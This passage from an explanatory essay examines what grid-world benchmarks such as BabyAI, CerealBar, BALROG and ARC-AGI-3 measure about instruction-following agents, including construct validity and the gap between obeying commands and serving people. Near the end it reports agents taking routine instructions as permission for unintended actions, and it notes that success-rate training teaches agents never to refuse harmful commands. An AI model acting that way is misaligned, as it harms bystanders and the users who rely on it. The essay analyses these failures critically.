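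When the automated follower carried out the instructions from recorded games, it earned an average of 0.62 points, about 9% of the 6.66 it could have earned by copying the human follower exactly. When it played with live human leaders, the pairs averaged 6.2 points, almost half of the 12.7 that pairs of people scored. A recorded leader doesn't react when the follower goes wrong, and most of the later instructions then become impossible. A live leader can give a new instruction or fetch the card themselves. Leaders also gave the automated follower shorter instructions, averaging 8.5 words instead of 12.3, and used about half as many different words.

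The live score therefore measures the pair, and much of the improvement came from people adjusting to the program. Many of them found it frustrating to work with. The program did use language to some extent, since removing the instructions reduced its share of the available points on development games from 18.1% to 4.6%. It could also see the whole landscape, an unfair advantage that at least one leader noticed and exploited by just naming the cards.

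Later researchers used CerealBar to study other parts of the exchange. *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (2021) examines how leaders' instructions change as they gain experience, using 795 of the games between people. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), the program takes the leader's role and learns to write instructions by observing how people carry them out. The game's successor, *CB2* (2023), can hide the patterns on the cards from the follower, so the leader has to remember that the two players know different things. The leader can also cancel an instruction while the follower is carrying it out.

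CerealBar meets Bisk and colleagues' condition that a learner should need a human partner, but its follower can't reply to the leader. It also has only one leader, whose instructions the follower should always obey, and no bystanders. None of the grid experiments described here tests the last two rows of Anna's table, where the agent has to weigh one person's request against another's instructions or needs. Among them, only CoinThief has a character that demands something it has no right to, and its rules reward the agent for handing over every coin the thief can see.

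## What a grid-world score says about general-purpose agents

A BabyAI score of 87 out of 90 means that an agent completed 87 particular missions in simulated rooms. People who quote the score usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent would follow instructions well in an office or a house. Concluding that it would requires three inferences: from the sampled missions to all missions of the same kind, from the grid to other environments, and from obeying a command to serving the person who gave it.

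Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to measure things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied it to language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

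The review distinguishes several kinds of validity. Content validity is whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the ability. Ecological validity is whether the test is relevant to real settings, and predictive validity is whether its scores forecast later performance. Convergent validity is whether the scores agree with those on tests of similar abilities. BabyAI has good content validity as a test of carrying out commands about objects in a grid, but much less as a test of following instructions in general, because it leaves out the speaker.

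Many newer benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Bean and colleagues found that 53% of the papers they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who rated the same papers agreed only moderately.

### From sampled missions to all missions

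BabyAI is strongest on this first inference. Its generator can draw as many random missions as an experimenter wants. Only 17% of the reviewed benchmarks sampled any of their tasks at random. The remaining uncertainty is ordinary sampling error. For an agent that completes 87 of 90 missions, the usual 95% range for its true success rate is about 91% to 99%. An agent that completes 30 of 30 missions, the number in Huang and colleagues' test set, might still fail almost one mission in ten.

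A larger problem is saturation, when the better models all score close to the maximum. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, had reached that point on four of BALROG's five BabyAI tasks by August 2026. Suppose one model has a true success rate of 98% and another has 99.5%. An experimenter would need about 850 missions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while BALROG uses at most 125. Even with enough missions, the result would only show which model fails less often on easy tasks, not which is better at hard ones.

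The same test can still reveal a weak agent. A model with a true success rate of 60% would complete about 15 of 25 missions, whereas one with a rate of 98% would complete fewer than 22 only about once in 700 tests. However, a low score may come from the set-up, as when Qwen3.8-27B scored 17% with a prompt that held only three observations. A low score is therefore a good reason to read the record of the agent's actions before drawing conclusions about the model.

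### From BabyAI to harder games

BALROG makes it possible to compare environments because the same models play all six of its games. Paglieri and colleagues included BabyAI as a well-known environment that they expected to be relatively easy. Crafter is a survival game that resembles a flat version of Minecraft. In Baba Is AI, the player changes the rules by pushing blocks with words on them. NetHack is a dungeon game that takes people years to master, and MiniHack consists of short puzzles, mazes and fights that run on NetHack's software. These are the results from 2024, now of historical interest:

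| Model | BabyAI | Crafter | Baba Is AI | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 33.1% | 33.7% | 10.0% | about 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 73.2% | 31.2% | 40.0% | 7.5% | about 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 32.7% | 37.5% | 15.0% | about 0.6% |

The NetHack figures follow from the models' published averages over all six games. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best NetHack score that year, 1.57%, but the team could afford to test it only on that game.

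The columns use different scales, so the differences between them mean little. BabyAI missions count as completed or not, and Crafter's score is the share of 22 achievements that the agent unlocks. NetHack's score depends on how deep the agent gets in the dungeon and how experienced its character becomes. BALROG uses records of human games to estimate how often players who got that far went on to win, and that estimate is the score. A NetHack score of 20% means that about one in five human games that got as far ended in a win.

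Still, scores below 2% mean that the models had barely begun NetHack. Their BabyAI scores gave little indication of this because BabyAI requires so few of the same skills. Paglieri and colleagues classify BabyAI as a test of navigation and exploration. NetHack also requires managing resources, working out hidden rules, planning far ahead, and recognising which of many earlier actions led to a success or failure.

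NetHack games are also far longer than BabyAI missions, with tens of thousands of actions in a full game compared with around ten in a mission. An agent that makes one fatal mistake per 1,000 actions on average would get through ten actions safely 99% of the time, through 1,000 actions 37% of the time, and through 10,000 actions about once in 22,000 attempts. On ten-action missions, it would score almost the same as an agent that makes a fatal mistake every 100,000 actions.

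GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked. Models also left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game, even though they could explain in a separate conversation why this was a bad idea. BabyAI rarely reveals this kind of failure to apply knowledge, because a wrong move there usually wastes only one step.

BabyAI scores still helped show which models were better. BALROG's twelve text-mode models rank in very similar orders on BabyAI and Crafter, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means identical order). The correlation between BabyAI and MiniHack is 0.60, though MiniHack scores come from only 40 attempts per model, so many models are tied. This is some evidence of convergent validity. The rankings probably agree because large, well-trained models were better at everything, not because Crafter uses the skills BabyAI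 tests.

Newer models have improved at the harder games without mastering them. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces BALROG leaderboard figures in which Gemini 3 Pro averages 57.3% on Crafter, 40.0% on MiniHack and 6.8% on NetHack. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single NetHack episode on the leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6%. That is the best of five attempts, so it can't be compared directly with Gemini's average.

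How the agent stores its experience strongly affects these scores. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 a complete log of its play, which it could search with code, and let it play the same NetHack dungeon five times in a row. Its best score over the five games averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. Wu, Zhu and colleagues raised an older open model's score on Crafter from 25% to 51% by improving only how it kept and consulted notes. A NetHack score therefore measures a model together with its memory system. So does a BabyAI score, although memory matters less there because the missions are short.

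Huang and colleagues also tried their program-writing method outside BabyAI. With it, GPT-5.4-mini scored close to 100% on its hardest BabyAI task but below 30% on Crafter. The ranking of methods also changed between benchmarks. On BabyAI, the programs clearly beat an alternative in which the agent only revised its written instructions, but the two tied for the highest success rate on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of primary-school science.

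### Training on the test

The agreement between BabyAI and Crafter scores in 2024 depended on nobody having trained the models specifically for BabyAI. According to *AgentGym-RL*, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% on BabyAI after reinforcement learning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable general model, scored 87.8% without such training. Training a model to do well on BabyAI is reasonable, but its score is then weak evidence of its general ability.

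Solving BabyAI doesn't require a general-purpose agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says that a simple reinforcement learning algorithm could easily solve it, though "easily" is an overstatement, since the 2018 agent needed around a million practice episodes for GoToLocal. Anyone who wants to use BabyAI to compare general models has to know what each model trained on, and companies often don't publish this.

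Training on BabyAI also tests more directly whether the skill transfers. If BabyAI taught instruction following in general, training on it should help with other tasks. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, this training made one model worse at using a simulated online shop and another better, so the gain on BabyAI did not predict whether a model would get better or worse at the shop.

### A grid world without instructions

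ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, also takes place on a grid but does not tell the agent the goal. The agent sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can move, click on a cell, undo or reset. It has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. In one game that Fox and colleagues describe, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the agent's earlier path, and the agent must plan its runs so that the ghosts hold switches open.

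The score for each level depends on efficiency. If a typical successful human player needs h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score is

min((h / a)², 1.15).

ARC-AGI-3's formula gives 25% to an agent that uses twice as many actions as the human, which penalises trial and error much more heavily than BabyAI's reward does. In BabyAI's PickupDist level, an agent that tries all five objects in 35 steps gets a reward of 0.84, and one that goes straight to the right object in six steps gets 0.97. If six steps were the human baseline, ARC-AGI-3's formula would give the first agent 3% and the second 100%. This scoring would make it much easier to distinguish agents that read the command from agents that only search.

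When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the same set-up in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

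The set-up matters here even more than in NetHack. In the standard version, only the notes a model writes carry over from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.50% at launch, reached 42.4% on the public games when Fox and colleagues gave it coding tools and a searchable log. A low score on a new kind of test can therefore be poor evidence of what the same model will be able to do with better tools.

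ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can discover its goal, which BabyAI leaves out almost completely because its commands state the goal and the agent only has to find the means. The 2026 results show that frontier models can do this in an unfamiliar world, without anyone spelling out the task. But the goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game is fixed, and the game confirms when the agent has reached it. The agent can also experiment without damaging anything that matters, whereas it would not be acceptable for an agent to try every door in Anna's house to find out which key she wanted. ARC Prize itself notes that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

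### From template commands to human wording

In BabyAI, a program writes the commands. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) tested whether training on such commands prepares an agent to follow instructions from people. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D room with a bed, a tray and three movable objects. The commands followed a template, as in "put a mug on the tray", and used 19 different words.

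For the final test, the team showed people a red object and a white bed or tray and had them write a request to put the object on it without mentioning the colours. The requests used 180 different words and included spelling mistakes and wrong names, such as "Put the tractor on the bed" for a toy train. Putting the wrong object on the bed or tray ended the episode, so the agent couldn't succeed by trying every combination.

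Some of the agents used BERT, an early language model already trained on ordinary text. Some trained on commands with occasional simulated typing errors, and some split words into smaller pieces, which helps with misspellings.

| Agent | Template commands | Synonyms for both objects | Human wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, whole words | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| No pretraining, word pieces | 98% | 10% | 42% |
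| No pretraining, word pieces, typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT, typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Human players | not tested | not tested | 69% |

All five agents had near-perfect scores on template commands, but their success with human wording ranged from 36% to 70%. The template score therefore did not predict how well an agent would handle instructions written by people. Pretraining explained only part of the improvement. Word pieces and simulated typing errors raised success from 36% to 56% without BERT, and BERT without the typing errors reached only 43%.

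The best agent matched the human players, though only five people took part. Hill and colleagues conclude that 69% must have been close to the best possible score, because some requests were wrong or unclear. For example, a person might write "Put a toy on the bed" when every object in the room could be a toy. Neither the agent nor the human players could ask what the writer meant, so the score reflects the limits of one-way instructions as well as the players' understanding.

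These results are from 2020, and current language models handle spelling mistakes and synonyms far better than BERT did. But a model can still depend on one fixed wording. In 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model trained in a simulated household failed most tasks when synonyms replaced the names of objects.

What an agent learns from a command also affects whether the skill will transfer. An agent can learn a policy, which determines what to do in each situation, or a reward function, which measures how well a situation satisfies the command. Suppose an agent has to bring a cup to the kitchen. A policy learned in one house may consist of habits, such as turning left at the stairs, that are useless in another house. A reward for having the cup in the kitchen still applies there, although the agent has to work out a new route. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues,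 2019) found that in realistic simulated scenes, rewards learned from language transferred to new tasks and environments, while policies learned directly performed poorly. BabyAI's success rate can't distinguish the two kinds of learning when the test missions look like the training missions.

Hill and colleagues hoped to apply their method to robots but warned that recognising and handling objects would probably be much harder in reality. The most direct way to check whether BabyAI scores predict performance elsewhere would be to give the same group of agents both BabyAI missions and tasks on a robot, in a home or in office software. The group would have to include agents trained on BabyAI, because their scores are the most likely to mislead.

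### From obeying a command to serving a user

Even an agent whose skill carried over perfectly to a real house would have learned to satisfy commands, and the person giving a command usually wants something more. The verifier can't measure the difference. In the following cases, it would give full marks to an agent that served Anna or Ben badly:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Counts as success in BabyAI | Would serve people better |
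|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "pick up the key", when there are two | picking up either key | finding out which key Anna needs |
| Conflicting | "open the red door", after Ben asked for it to stay shut | opening the door | checking who decides about the door |
| Harmful | "put the box next to the door", which traps Ben in his room | putting the box there | warning Anna or refusing |

An agent that refused in the third case would run out of steps and score 0, the same as an agent that didn't understand the words. Training an agent to maximise its success rate on such missions would teach it never to refuse.

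Tests based on office work come closer to measuring the difference. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes results for HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark modelled on how professionals follow company policy. Agents use internal and external tools in five business fields. A handbook resembles part of what a user leaves unsaid, because employees are expected to follow its rules even when a request doesn't repeat them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 36.6%.

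These models are much stronger than the small one that nearly saturates BabyAI, so being able to carry out short commands is clearly not enough for this work. But the low scores don't show that the models misjudged what people wanted, because they may also have overlooked a rule in a long document or used a tool incorrectly. Surge AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, designed the test. A written policy is easier to follow than an unwritten expectation, so HANDBOOK.md covers only part of what the verifier misses.

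Deployed agents provide another kind of evidence. According to ABC News, OpenAI described cases in October 2026 in which its agents took routine instructions as permission for actions that nobody had intended. Such reports can reveal problems that no test designer thought of, but they don't give a failure rate because they omit how many similar instructions the agents carried out without trouble.

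### The case for small worlds

Researchers who use grid worlds can accept most of these limits and still defend them as tools for controlled experiments. A small world takes little compute to run, its scoring is exact, the experimenter can change one thing at a time, and the cause of a failure is easier to find. Paglieri and colleagues similarly argue that simulations where behaviour is easy to interpret are crucial for building safe agents.

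Testing on a simple grid world such as BabyAI can save a lot of money. Testing GPT-6 Astra once on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up at its highest level of reasoning cost about $26,000, and a single recorded game of NetHack can fill more than 700,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). Huang and colleagues tested their whole learning system in three environments, but because of the expense they removed its parts one at a time only on BabyAI. Without an inexpensive environment, they might not have run that experiment at all. However, their main comparison had already shown that the ranking of methods on BabyAI didn't hold on ScienceWorld, so the parts that matter most on BabyAI may not be the ones that matter most elsewhere.

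The verifier applies the same rule every time, without the disagreements that human judges have, which makes it very useful for comparing two versions of an agent. But the rule can still reward the wrong behaviour, as the case of Ben's blocked door shows. Richer games have the same problem. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that experts can win NetHack while deliberately keeping their in-game score fairly low, so the game's own points are also an imperfect measure of progress.

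The better argument for grid worlds is that the experimenter controls them. An experimenter can test whether an agent uses a word by giving it two BabyAI missions that differ only in that word. A home or an office offers few such pairs. Finding the cause of a failure is also much harder in long tasks. Wu, Zhu and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to record a location at step 50 of a game and gets lost at step 800. A person can read the whole record of a ten-step mission in a minute.

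Bean and colleagues support this use of small tests. They recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately and checking the skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. They mention navigating a two-dimensional map as an ability that researchers can test alone, whereas "agentic capabilities" combine many abilities, including recognising what a user intends.

Testing the parts separately has two weaknesses. First, agents can have two skills and still fail at a task that needs both. Kovač and colleagues' agents, for example, learned to follow pointing and to use doors but couldn't follow pointing to a door. Second, the grid itself may cause a failure. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues' agents applied familiar verbs to new objects more often in a 3D room than in a grid seen from above, so an experimenter who had tested only the grid would have underestimated how well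 that kind of network generalises.

Small worlds are therefore most useful alongside a richer test with the same objects and actions. Suppose an agent in a task with two people has to work out which key Anna needs, and it brings her the wrong one. The experimenter can then give it the same room with the command "pick up the red key". If it fails this too, it may have trouble with the words, the objects or the controls. If it succeeds, it can handle all three, and the experimenter should look at how it chose a key for Anna.
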